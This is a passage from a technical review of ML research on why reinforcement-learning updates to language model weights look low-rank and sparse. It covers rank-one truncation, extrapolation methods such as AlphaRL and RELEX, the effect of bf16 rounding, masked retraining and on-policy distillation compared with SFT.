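Squaring the share shows that the component accounts for only 3.7% of the sum of squares. That is far above the roughly 0.1% expected in a random 4096 × 4096 matrix, so the component reflects real structure in the update, but the other components hold the remaining 96%. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in the updates of several RL models: one large singular value, a quick drop, and then a long tail that falls almost in a straight line and holds nearly all of the total. They say that without the rescaling, the leading component would be too small to have an effect. Cai and colleagues varied the scale and found that accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off, with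 the best result at about 0.7 of the full norm.

Rescaling also makes the SFT comparison hard to interpret. For the SFT model, α is about 13, and the update is already about a thousand times as large as the one from DAPO. The SFT model started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 73.9% on MATH before any training, according to *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The truncated SFT model scores only 2.5% of what the trained model does, which is far below the base model's score, so the large change in one direction has broken the model and not just removed what SFT taught it.

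Stranger still, the last column shows that dropping the smallest tenth of the singular values cut the SFT model's score by more than half. Those values can account for at most a tenth of the sum of squares, and usually account for much less, so rank alone can hardly explain the drop. Some other difference between the original and rebuilt models may be responsible, such as how weights that are not in matrices were treated.

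Ye and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the rank-one result in RL, but it does not explain why RL should differ from SFT. In their derivation, each token contributes a rank-one matrix δxᵀ to the gradient of a layer h = Wx, where δ measures how the objective changes with the layer's output. The total gradient is an average of these matrices. This is also true of SFT and any other training of the same layer, and an average of many rank-one matrices can have any rank.

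### How much of the gain survives

The 99% figure is a ratio of total scores. Cai and colleagues call it relative accuracy, and in their abstract they describe it as recovering over 99% of the "performance gains". These are different quantities:

score retained = truncated / trained

gain recovered = (truncated − base) / (trained − base)

If the base model scores 60, the trained model 80 and the truncated model 79, the truncated model retains 98.75% of the trained model's score but recovers 95% of the gain. A model that learned nothing would still retain 75% of the score. The percentage of the score retained therefore overstates how much of the gain is kept, especially when the base model is already good.

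For math, measuring the share of the gain recovered, instead of the share of the score retained, lowers the result only slightly. Wei and colleagues' own RL run took Qwen3-8B-Base from 73.9% to 88.5% on MATH. With those endpoints, retaining 99.17% of the score would mean recovering about 95% of the gain. Cai and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to play Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, against copies of itself. It won 3% of games against one of Google's Gemini models early in training and 65% at the end, while the final rank-one model won 62%. Because the early win rate was so low, the share of the score retained and the share of the gain recovered are both about 95%.

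Reducing an update to one rescaled component harms other abilities more. Ye and colleagues tested five trained models before and after this reduction on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions; the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro; and SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. Most scores fell by 3 to 7 points. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-R1 are the most useful because Ye and colleagues also tested the model it started from.

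| Test | Starting model | After RL | Largest component only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| SafetyBench | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, the only one of the four tests that RL improved, the truncated model retained 94% of the fully updated model's score but only 58% of the gain. On the other three, it did worse than the starting model. Ye and colleagues infer that the smaller components maintain the model's general abilities. But the starting model had these abilities without any update, so the losses must come from the amplified leading component. The smaller components may offset this harm in the full update, or the harm may occur only because the leading component was rescaled. Testing that component at its original size would help distinguish these explanations.

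Unlike the other models in the group, a Llama reasoning model improved after truncation, and its SafetyBench score rose from 45.2 to 66.1. Its training had combined RL with two rounds of SFT, and Ye and colleagues think truncation undid some of the forgetting that SFT had caused.

In a more demanding experiment, they truncated the update during training, replacing the accumulated update with its largest rank-one component every ten steps of GRPO. Training rewards were clearly lower than in a normal run, but test accuracy fell only marginally, both for a Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle and for a Llama model on grade-school math. This is stronger evidence than truncating a finished update, because later steps could build only on what the rank-one component had kept. SafetyBench scores again fell.

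Components other than the leading one can also improve reasoning. Cai and colleagues added other single components to the base model one at a time, and several of the larger ones improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first. Ye and colleagues trained a rank-one LoRA adapter and found that its update had a cosine similarity near zero with the leading component from full training. Many different small changes may therefore draw out much the same reasoning. As some support for this, Cai and colleagues found that when they gave the base model the first 20 tokens of a rank-one model's solution and let it continue alone, its accuracy approached that of the fully trained model.

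### Extrapolating the path of training

If the leading component also moved in a straight line during training, a developer could stop early and extrapolate its final value. Cai and colleagues based a method called AlphaRL on this idea. At each early checkpoint, they record the vector u₁, scaled to the size of the update, and the model's accuracy relative to the fully trained model. They fit a linear relationship between the two, solve for the vector that corresponds to a relative accuracy of 1, and combine it with v₁ to make a new rank-one update.

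The evidence for the straight line is an average R² of 0.914, where 1 would be a perfect fit. That R² means little because the fitting method, partial least squares, would fit even random vectors almost perfectly. It finds the combination of the vector's entries that best tracks accuracy, and the vector has thousands of entries while there are usually far fewer checkpoints.

Predicting a later model is a better test, and here the results are mixed. Using checkpoints from the first 40% of training on Qwen3-8B-Base, AlphaRL produced these averages over six benchmarks:

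| Algorithm | At 40% of training | With AlphaRL | Fully trained | Share of the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 | 47% |

RLOO is another RL algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Cai and colleagues summarize their results as a speedup of up to 2.5 times that retains over 96% of reasoning performance. They fitted the method to test accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks. Calculating relative accuracy also requires the final model's score, which a developer who stopped training early would not have.

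Wei and colleagues reran AlphaRL on Qwen3-8B-Base using only the first 20% of training. It reached 85.0% on MATH, compared with 88.5% for full training. This is 96% of the full-training score, but 76% of the gain over the base model. Across six math benchmarks, it recovered 66% of the gain.

Their own method, RELEX, did better. Using the first 15% to 20% of training, it matched the fully trained model on MATH for two smaller models and recovered 92% of the gain for Qwen3-8B-Base. They too call their method rank-one, but in a different sense. They flatten each matrix's update into a row, stack the rows from successive checkpoints, and take the SVD of the stack. The leading direction describes how the whole matrix moves during training, so a run that moved in a straight line toward a full-rank update would still count as rank one.

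Wei and colleagues report that a straight line fits progress along this direction with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. In the matrix they show in detail, the first direction accounts for 81.4% of the variance in the top five. For comparison, if each step moved the weights the same distance in a fresh random direction, the leading direction would account for about 84% of the variance in the top five, and a straight line would fit progress along it with an R² of 0.96. Extrapolating such a random walk from step 75 to step 500 would give an update with a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to the walk's actual update at step 500. Wei and colleagues also measured 0.35 for RELEX on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

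Yet RELEX clearly does not extrapolate noise, because that same model scored 71.6% on MATH, compared with 48.2% before training and 71.5% after all 500 steps. Plausibly, most of the movement in the weights is close to random, and a small steady part improves accuracy. Extrapolation magnifies the steady part, but this helps only up to a point. With Qwen3-4B-Base and a window of 125 steps, accuracy peaked at 84.9% when RELEX extrapolated to step 400 and fell to 50.9% at step 1,000. The best window also differed between models.

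Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, give better evidence of steady movement because they fitted lines to the values of individual weights over training. The R² values cluster near 0.8 in RLVR runs and near 0.4 in SFT from the same model. A random walk with no drift averages about 0.44, which the SFT weights resemble, so only the RLVR results suggest steady movement. The pattern held for other algorithms, for models of up to 32 billion parameters, and when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent.

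Extrapolation may not need low rank. Wang and colleagues extrapolate each weight linearly from two checkpoints, without an SVD. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 87.2% on MATH for Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 85.0% for AlphaRL and 87.4% for RELEX. Papers also disagree about whether the leading component moves in a line. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that it evolves nonlinearly, and trains a separate network to predict it.

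### Compressing dense updates

Researchers had found that SFT updates were highly redundant before anyone measured the sparsity of RL updates. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu and colleagues (2023) randomly deleted each entry of an SFT update with probability p, then divided the surviving entries by 1 − p to keep each entry's expected value the same. Models often worked nearly as well after 90% of the update's entries were deleted, and in some cases 99%.

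This works because each output of a layer is the sum of thousands of small contributions. Deleting some and enlarging others introduces random errors that largely cancel, while the contributions that training built up point the same way and survive. At p = 0.9, the norm of the error is about three times that of the update. The method therefore works only if the update is small, and Yu and colleagues found that it failed for models that had gone through extensive further pretraining.

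*BitDelta* (Liu et al., 2024) stores only the sign of every entry in the update, plus one shared magnitude per matrix. It then adjusts these magnitudes so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the original fine-tuned model. Storing one bit per weight for the update preserved most of the performance of fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion weights.

SFT updates can therefore be compressed severely without much harm to the model, even though the SFT model in Cai and colleagues' experiment collapsed. The methods distort the update differently. Random deletion preserves every direction on average, whereas truncation with rescaling puts the whole norm into one direction. Random deletion also makes a dense SFT update 90% sparse and, by the random-matrix argument, almost surely full rank. The update would then look like an RL update in both sparsity and rank, although the model behaved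 much as it did before.

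## How rounding hides small updates

A pair of checkpoints shows only the weights at the start and end of training. Several groups have logged the weights at every optimizer step, which shows how training can update nearly every weight while leaving most stored values unchanged.

### What happens in a single step

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with GRPO on math problems: three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. They trained each model with four random seeds, running each for 400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. After each step, they compared every bf16 weight bit for bit with its value one step earlier.

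In all five models, about 99% of the weights were identical before and after a training step, and the share stayed above 98% even in the steps that changed the most weights. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, so a lack of gradient can't explain why most of them stayed the same.

Small changes disappear when the computer rounds the 32-bit master weights to bf16. The gap between the two copies that *SparseRL-Sync* reports for GRPO also appeared in four other RL setups with the same Qwen3 model, including one that trains on slightly outdated answers and one that trains agents. In all five, each step changed only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights. This percentage depends heavily on the number format. In the GRPO run, 2.4% of the weights changed when rounded to FP16, which has ten fraction bits, compared with 0.61% in bf16, which has seven, and 0.07% in the coarser FP8.

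The number of changed values matters in large RL systems, which often train the model on some machines and generate its answers on others, so the trainer must keep sending out new weights. If it sends only the bf16 values that changed, along with their positions, the other machines can rebuild exactly the same model. Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSESync, sent an average of 108 megabytes per update for a 7-billion-weight model instead of the full 14 gigabytes. *SparseRL-Sync* reports 60 to 101 times less traffic for models with 8 to 671 billion weights, and *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes several other systems that use the same idea.

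### Why the stored value stays the same

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it changes the weight by

Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were a thousand times larger, m and √v would both grow a thousandfold and the step would stay almost the same. What matters is how consistent the gradients are. A constant gradient gives a ratio of 1, so the weight moves by η, while a gradient that keeps switching sign gives a ratio near 0. The ratio can exceed 1 when gradients suddenly grow, but with the settings in these runs it cannot exceed about 7.3.

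Rounding to bf16 picks the nearest available value, so each stored value covers an interval that reaches halfway to its neighbors. A weight at the center of its interval has to move by half the spacing, which is between |w|/512 and |w|/256, before the stored value changes.

For a weight of about 0.02, the spacing between representable values is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.000122, so the weight has to move half that distance, about 0.000061, to round to a new value. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, that takes just over 20 full-size steps in the same direction. The table gives the number of such steps for other weights and learning rates.

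| Size of the weight | Distance to the edge of its interval | Steps at 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000019 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.0000076 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000031 | 31 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | 62 | 21 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 245 | 82 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 0.0039 | 3,907 | 1,303 | 391 |

The last row supports the earlier suggestion that rounding keeps layer normalization weights, which are often around 1, from changing.

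The median weight magnitude ranged from 0.010 to 0.018 across the five models. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for a single step of size η to change their rounded value, assuming each weight started at the center of its rounding interval. The measured share of unchanged weights was higher, at 99%, probably because inconsistent gradients made many steps much smaller than η.

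### How small moves add up

If a weight's gradient always has the same sign, its updates add up in the master weights and the stored value eventually changes. If the sign is random at each step, the updates mostly cancel, and the weight's typical distance from its starting value grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The weight of 0.02 would then need about 400 (20²) steps on average to change, which is the full length of these runs.

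RL gradients seem closer to the random case. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was −0.007 in RL and 0.997 in SFT, so SFT steps added up in the same direction far more than RL steps did.

Accumulation explains why more weights change over a whole run than over one step. But the total grows much more slowly than the sum of the per-step changes. If every step changed a different 1% of the weights, 8 steps would change 8% and 32 steps would change 32%. Miahi and Belilovsky found that less than 2% had changed after 8 steps and less than 3% after 32.

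The same weights must therefore be changing repeatedly. According to *SparseRL-Sync*, by the tenth step about three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier step, whereas random selection would give at most 6%. Many of these are probably very small weights, or weights near the edge of an interval that cross it back and forth. Other weights drift slowly toward an edge, so the total keeps growing. Over whole GRPO runs with Adam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found that 8% to 13% of the weights had changed. (Plain gradient descent changed far fewer, as the next section discusses.)

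### The learning rate

Since Adam's steps scale with the learning rate, a higher rate should move more weights far enough to change their rounded values. Miahi and Belilovsky confirmed this by testing a range of learning rates. As the rate rose, the share of unchanged weights fell, both between consecutive steps and between steps further apart. However, rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable, and all the rates that worked left most weights unchanged at each step. They conclude that RL updates look sparse because stable RL requires small steps.

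Over the first 20 steps of training, the learning rate rose from zero to its full value and the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. That share then recovered to between 99% and 99.5% over the next 20 to 30 steps, although the learning rate stayed the same. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's running averages settling. The learning rate is therefore the main influence on sparsity in these runs, but the consistency of the gradients matters too.

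Training on outdated answers had much less effect. When the answers were up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5% of the weights still did not change at each step. This is some evidence that per-step sparsity does not depend on training with fresh samples, although a model from 31 steps earlier is still very similar to the current one.

The stability limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ does not hold in every training setup. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, two to ten times the limit. The limit presumably depends on the model, the batch size and the details of the algorithm.

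### Training in 32 bits

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether sparse updates could explain why RL makes models forget less than SFT does. They trained models on math, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty. The RL updates were sparse in bf16, but when they repeated the training in 32 bits, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed equally well. The updates had full rank with every training method they tried. They describe this result in a few sentences and give no sparsity percentages.

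We should expect this result if gradients are dense. Near 0.02, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a step of 3 × 10⁻⁶ crosses about 1,600 of them, and the stored value of almost any weight with a nonzero gradient will change. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that RL leaves most weights unchanged. It does not show that RL moves all weights by similar distances, because a count of changed 32-bit weights treats a move of 10⁻⁸ the same as a move of 10⁻⁴.

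Equal performance also suggests that rounding did little harm in these RL runs, but it can do serious harm when the training software keeps no master weights. The optimizer then adds each step directly to the bf16 weight, and any step that rounds away is lost. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured this loss in robot-control models trained on recorded demonstrations. In SmolVLA, a small model, rounding erased 79% to 99% of the changes at each logged step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and 96% to 99.95% at 10⁻⁵. Storing the trainable weights in 32 bits raised the success rate on simulated object-handling tasks from 55.2% to 69.5% at the higher learning rate, and from 0.1% to 49.3% at the lower one.

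These robot models learned by supervised training, so rounding can hide or erase updates in any kind of training with small enough steps. Singh's results also show that rounding can erase much of what the model should have learned. It is unclear why Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such loss. Their bf16 runs may have kept master weights, or their tasks may have needed only the changes that survived.

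The same ambiguity affects Miahi and Belilovsky's main results. They explain the sparsity using master weights, but an appendix refers to the main runs as "pure BF16", which would mean those runs had no master weights. They also ran the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with master weights, and more than 99.4% of its bf16 weights were unchanged at each step. Per-step sparsity is therefore high either way, but the changes that rounding hides are kept only if there are master weights. A released bf16 checkpoint looks much the same in both cases.

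### Small weights change first

Because small weights need fewer steps to change, rounding alone would create some of the overlap between runs described earlier. Zhu and colleagues found that the weights RL changed included more of the smallest weights than a random selection would.

A rough calculation suggests that this effect is large. It assumes that the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve centered on zero, and that each run shifts every weight by a random amount drawn from another bell curve, regardless of the weight's size. A stored weight changes when its shift exceeds half the bf16 spacing. The two runs' shifts are independent, so any overlap beyond chance comes from weight size alone.

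| Comparison | Measure | By chance | From weight size alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds, each changing 36.7% of weights | Share of changed weights in common | 36.7% | about 63% | about 60.5% |
| Five public RL models, each changing about 60% of one query matrix | Average Jaccard overlap | 0.43 | about 0.55 | 0.58 |

The first row uses the 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, and the second uses Zhu and colleagues' measurements. Weight size alone would account for all of the excess overlap in the first comparison and about four fifths of it in the second. The assumptions are too simple for these estimates to be exact. For the DPO and PRIME pair discussed earlier, the calculation predicts that 9.7% of all weights would change in both runs, but 7.6% did. Even so, the observed overlap is weak evidence that separate RL runs concentrate their updates on the same weights.

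In an experiment that seems to go further, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights within attention heads in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, and in one of these layers they also reordered the heads. This left the model's outputs unchanged. They then trained the altered model with RL and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to the chance level in the altered layers but stayed high in the others. They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's structure determines where updates land.

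But rotating a matrix also changes the size of the weight at each position, and reordering heads moves the small weights elsewhere. The overlap would therefore have fallen in the same way if weight size caused all of it. The experiment shows that the overlap depends on the starting weights, but it does not show which property of them is responsible.

### Whether rounding is the cause

Miahi and Belilovsky treat rounding as the reason that updates look sparse, as do Shenfeld and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding hides small changes, and they found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they think rounding only amplifies an underlying bias, in which RL consistently makes larger changes in some parts of the weight matrices than in others. This bias is central to their three-gate theory, which a later section covers.

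Their main argument is that their training software kept the optimizer's calculations in 32 bits. Small moves could therefore accumulate, so precision alone should not keep a weight unchanged for a whole run. This overlooks how much the moves can cancel. At their learning rate of 10⁻⁶, changing the stored value of a 0.02 weight takes about 61 full-size steps in the same direction, but about 3,700 if each step's direction is random. Most RL runs are shorter than that, so many weights would keep their stored values even if RL moved every part of the model by the same distance.

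The stripes that Zhu and colleagues found in the changed weights are better evidence for a bias. Rounding could produce them only if the rows and columns with many changes contained smaller weights. Anyone could check this using the starting model alone.

Rounding alone also cannot explain why RL and SFT differ. Developers release SFT models in bf16 too, yet most of their stored weights change. RL must therefore move the weights less in total, whether because of lower learning rates, less consistent gradients or something about the training data.

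Researchers could test whether RL also favors particular weights by comparing the 32-bit updates from separate runs, looking only at weights that started at the same size. If the same weights moved furthest in each run, rounding could not be the reason.

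## Training experiments that vary the data, the optimizer and the trainable weights

Researchers have tested what makes an update sparse by changing one factor in training and trying to hold the others fixed. They have varied the optimizer, which weights can change, how close the training data is to the model's own output, and how much feedback each answer gets.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

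If RL doesn't need the weights it leaves unchanged, freezing them from the start should make no difference. In their 2025 study, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They trained a model normally, with every weight free to change.
2. They made a mask m, with mᵢ = 1 for each weight that had changed and mᵢ = 0 for the rest.
3. They returned to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data, settings and number of steps, but multiplied each weight's gradient by mᵢ, so that only the subnetwork could change.
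4. They compared the two trained models.

| | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Weights equal in the two trained models, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Weights equal in the two trained models, tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| Test score, all weights trained | 40.3 | 69.8 |
| Test score, only the subnetwork trained | 41.9 | 72.2 |

The DPO scores are averages over five reasoning and knowledge tests for a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion weights. The PRIME scores are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Training the subnetwork alone was no worse in either case, but it is less clear whether it was better. The 2.4-point difference on MATH-500 is 12 problems, and the sampling error on a score near 70% is about 2 points.

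Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that the masked run produces nearly the same model as the full run. This is a stronger claim than the lottery ticket hypothesis, which proposes that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. That hypothesis doesn't require the subnetwork's weights to match those of the full network.

The perfect match at 10⁻⁴ is weak evidence for this conjecture. Both runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a weight would need 200 full-size steps in the same direction to move by 10⁻⁴, or around 40,000 steps in random directions. Even the starting model might match the fully trained one almost perfectly.

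Mukherjee and colleagues counted the weights in public checkpoints that match the starting model, using tolerances up to 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, the KTO-trained Eurus model matches in 96% of its weights. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the count to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for other models. At that tolerance, DeepScaleR matches its starting model in 94.2% of its weights, and an RL-trained vision-language model matches its own in 99.99%. JustRL, an RL model whose weights moved unusually far, matches in only 49%.

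The match at 10⁻⁵ is more informative, although much of it is automatic because the mask holds the frozen weights at their starting values. In the public Tulu DPO and Eurus PRIME checkpoints, 81.4% and 77.0% of the weights did not change. If the shares were similar in these runs, the two models matched on about 68% of the weights that DPO changed and 59% of those that PRIME changed, which is still substantial. Interpreting these figures also requires knowing how closely two ordinary runs with the same settings match.

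### Random masks and masks chosen in advance

The retraining experiment also lacks a control in which an equal number of randomly chosen weights can change. Yu and colleagues included one in their experiments on on-policy distillation, where a teacher model guides a student on the student's own answers. These are the best accuracies that each run reached:

| Trainable weights | AIME 2024 and 2025, 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model | Geometry problems, vision-language model |
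|---|---|---|
| All | 35.5% | 55.7% |
| Those that changed in the full run | 35.1% | 54.2% |
| An equal number chosen at random | 32.9% | 52.3% |

The learned masks did only somewhat better than the random ones. Before training, the Qwen model scored about 27% on the same two contests, in a test that allowed longer answers. Measured from that baseline, the random mask recovered roughly 70% of the gain. Yu and colleagues tried only one random mask in each setting.

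Rounding may account for some of the learned mask's advantage. A mask built from the weights that changed will favor small weights, which change most easily in bf16. A random mask of the same size includes many weights that are too large to change in a short run, so fewer of its weights probably change. In the vision-language model, full training changed 33.2% of the weights. If a random third of the weights changed at the same rate, only about 11% of all stored values would be different at the end.

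Both the learned masks and those in the 2025 study require a finished training run. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, chose theirs before training. They ranked the weights by the diagonal Fisher information,

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log P(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²],

where the model itself samples the answer y to each prompt x. This measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to weight i. It uses no rewards and no teacher.

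Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math with a variant of GRPO, running four seeds for each choice of trainable weights. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher values recovered 85% of full training's improvement on MATH-500, and training the top 5% recovered 99%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights did substantially worse. The starting model scored only 22.65%, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish and format answers, which could be easy to teach with few weights.

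The Fisher ranking also stayed fairly stable. Between 70% and 78% of the weights initially in the top group were still there at later checkpoints, up to step 1,000. These results show that a small, well-chosen set of weights is enough for much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues note that there may be many such sets.

### Training on data close to the model's own output

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse updates mainly to training on in-distribution data, meaning text that already has high probability under the current model. They reason that learning from such text should require little change to the weights. RL trains on such text because the model generates the answers itself. DPO can too, if the model first went through SFT on similar answers.

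Researchers ran SFT on in-distribution data and DPO on out-of-distribution data to separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective. One SFT run used rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to each problem and the developer trains it on the correct ones. RAFT++ repeats this process with new answers each time.

| Model | Method | In-distribution data? | Unchanged |
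|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++ | yes | 69.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO after SFT on similar data | yes | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | ordinary SFT | no | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO without SFT on similar data | no | 7.7% |

SFT can evidently produce sparse updates and DPO dense ones, so the objective alone does not determine how sparse an update is. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data either, since Mukherjee and colleagues give no learning rates or step counts for the new runs. The two runs on the model's own answers differ by 22 points even though they start from the same model, so something besides the data's closeness to the model's own output must have a large effect.

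The Zephyr result is especially hard to interpret. Hugging Face trained the public Zephyr 7B beta model with SFT and then DPO, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they compared it with. If it was the pretrained Mistral model, the count would include everything that SFT changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also give the figure as 6.8% in their text, instead of 7.7%.

They also tested two common ways of keeping a model near its starting point. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one. Gradient clipping, which shrinks a gradient when its norm is too large, also made little difference. This is unsurprising with Adam, which largely cancels the overall scale of the gradients.

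Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the in-distribution explanation. They show that the expected gradient gᵢ for a weight satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ S√Fᵢ,

where S depends on the kind of training. For RL, S is the typical spread of the rewards for answers to the same prompt. For SFT, it measures the mismatch between the example answers and the model's own distribution. If the examples are unfiltered samples from the model, S is zero and there is nothing to learn on average.

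With rejection sampling on a problem the model solves with probability p, the formula gives S = √((1 − p)/p). S is 0.5 if the model solves the problem 80% of the time, and 2 if it solves it 20% of the time. Answers the model would almost never write can make S very large.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the Fisher values are low because a change in a weight tends to shift the scores of the likely tokens by similar amounts. If a change raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally after "She drank a cup of", their relative probabilities stay the same. At the start of training, the average Fisher value per token was 16% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. After 1,000 steps, it was 4%.

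The bound applies to the size of the expected gradient at one step, while Adam's steps depend mostly on how consistent the gradients are. In-distribution data could still make Adam's updates smaller, because a small average gradient is easily outweighed by the noise of individual batches and the steps then mostly cancel, but the bound alone does not establish that this happens.

An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues also supports the idea that training on a model's own answers keeps its outputs close to where they started. They compared methods that differed in whether the model wrote its own answers and whether it learned from wrong ones. Methods that used the model's own answers produced smaller KL shifts for the same gain in accuracy, even when they did not penalize wrong answers. However, the comparison was of outputs, and a small change in outputs does not necessarily mean that few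 weights changed.

### On-policy distillation: the model's own answers with dense feedback

RL differs from SFT in the amount of feedback as well as in the source of the answers. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes RL as teaching a fixed number of bits per training episode, regardless of how many tokens the answer has. On-policy distillation can separate the two factors because the student still writes the answers but gets feedback on every token. For an answer y sampled from the student, training minimizes

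Σₜ D(P_teacher(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are. KL divergence is a common choice. If scarce feedback were the reason for sparse updates, these updates should be dense.

Updates can be sparse even when feedback is plentiful. Yu and colleagues examined seven models trained with such feedback for math, vision and agent tasks, and found that 64% to 83% of the weights were unchanged at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Counting only exact matches lowered these figures by less than 4 percentage points.

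The most useful comparisons start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Yu and colleagues used two RL models trained from it, DeepScaleR and JustRL, as teachers for the original model. With each teacher, they ran on-policy distillation and, separately, SFT on a fixed set of the teacher's answers.

| Training | Learning rate | Optimizer steps | Relative size of update | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
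| RL (DeepScaleR) | not given | not given | 0.07% | 77.9% |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 10⁻⁶ | about 530 | 0.05% | 83.0% |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 10⁻⁵ | about 2,800 | 0.83% | 26.6% |
| RL (JustRL) | not given | not given | 0.50% | 34.7% |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 10⁻⁶ | about 530 | 0.12% | 69.8% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 10⁻⁵ | about 2,800 | 0.72% | 29.0% |

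(The 530 steps are an estimate from about 17,000 prompts in batches of 128, with four optimizer steps per batch. The 2,800 steps come from the last saved checkpoint of the JustRL SFT run.)

JustRL is a counterexample to any simple form of the in-distribution explanation. It was trained on its own answers, yet RL changed almost as many of its weights as SFT did in the other runs. Long training may have caused this, as it probably did for the ProRL models.

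The density of the feedback may still have some effect. On the same set of geometry problems, RL changed 12% of the weights in the vision-language model, while on-policy distillation changed 33%. RL changed more weights than distillation in the DeepScaleR comparison, but that RL model came from a separate project with its own training recipe.

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, but that feedback may also carry less information than one would expect from the number of tokens, which weakens the method as a test of the scarcity explanation. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examines a form of on-policy distillation for writing code in which the teacher is the same model as the student with extra information. The token where teacher and student disagreed most was unrelated to the code's logic, such as part of a comment, in 45% to 71% of cases. It was the main cause of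 the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9%.

### Learning rate and length of training

Yu and colleagues describe the comparison between SFT and on-policy distillation as matched because the starting model, teacher and prompts are the same. However, SFT used ten times the learning rate and about five times as many steps.

In a rough calculation that allows for the SFT run's declining learning rate, its steps could move a weight about 26 times as far as those of on-policy distillation if they all pointed in the same direction, and about 14 times as far if their directions were random. The measured SFT updates were 17 times as large with the DeepScaleR teacher and 6 times as large with JustRL. The differences in step size and number of steps are therefore enough to account for the larger SFT updates, even if the source of the answers had no effect.

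Comparing intermediate checkpoints does not remove the problem. After 400 steps, SFT on JustRL's answers had left 43% of the weights unchanged, still far below the 70% for on-policy distillation. But by then, the maximum distance SFT could have moved each weight was already about six times the maximum for the entire distillation run.

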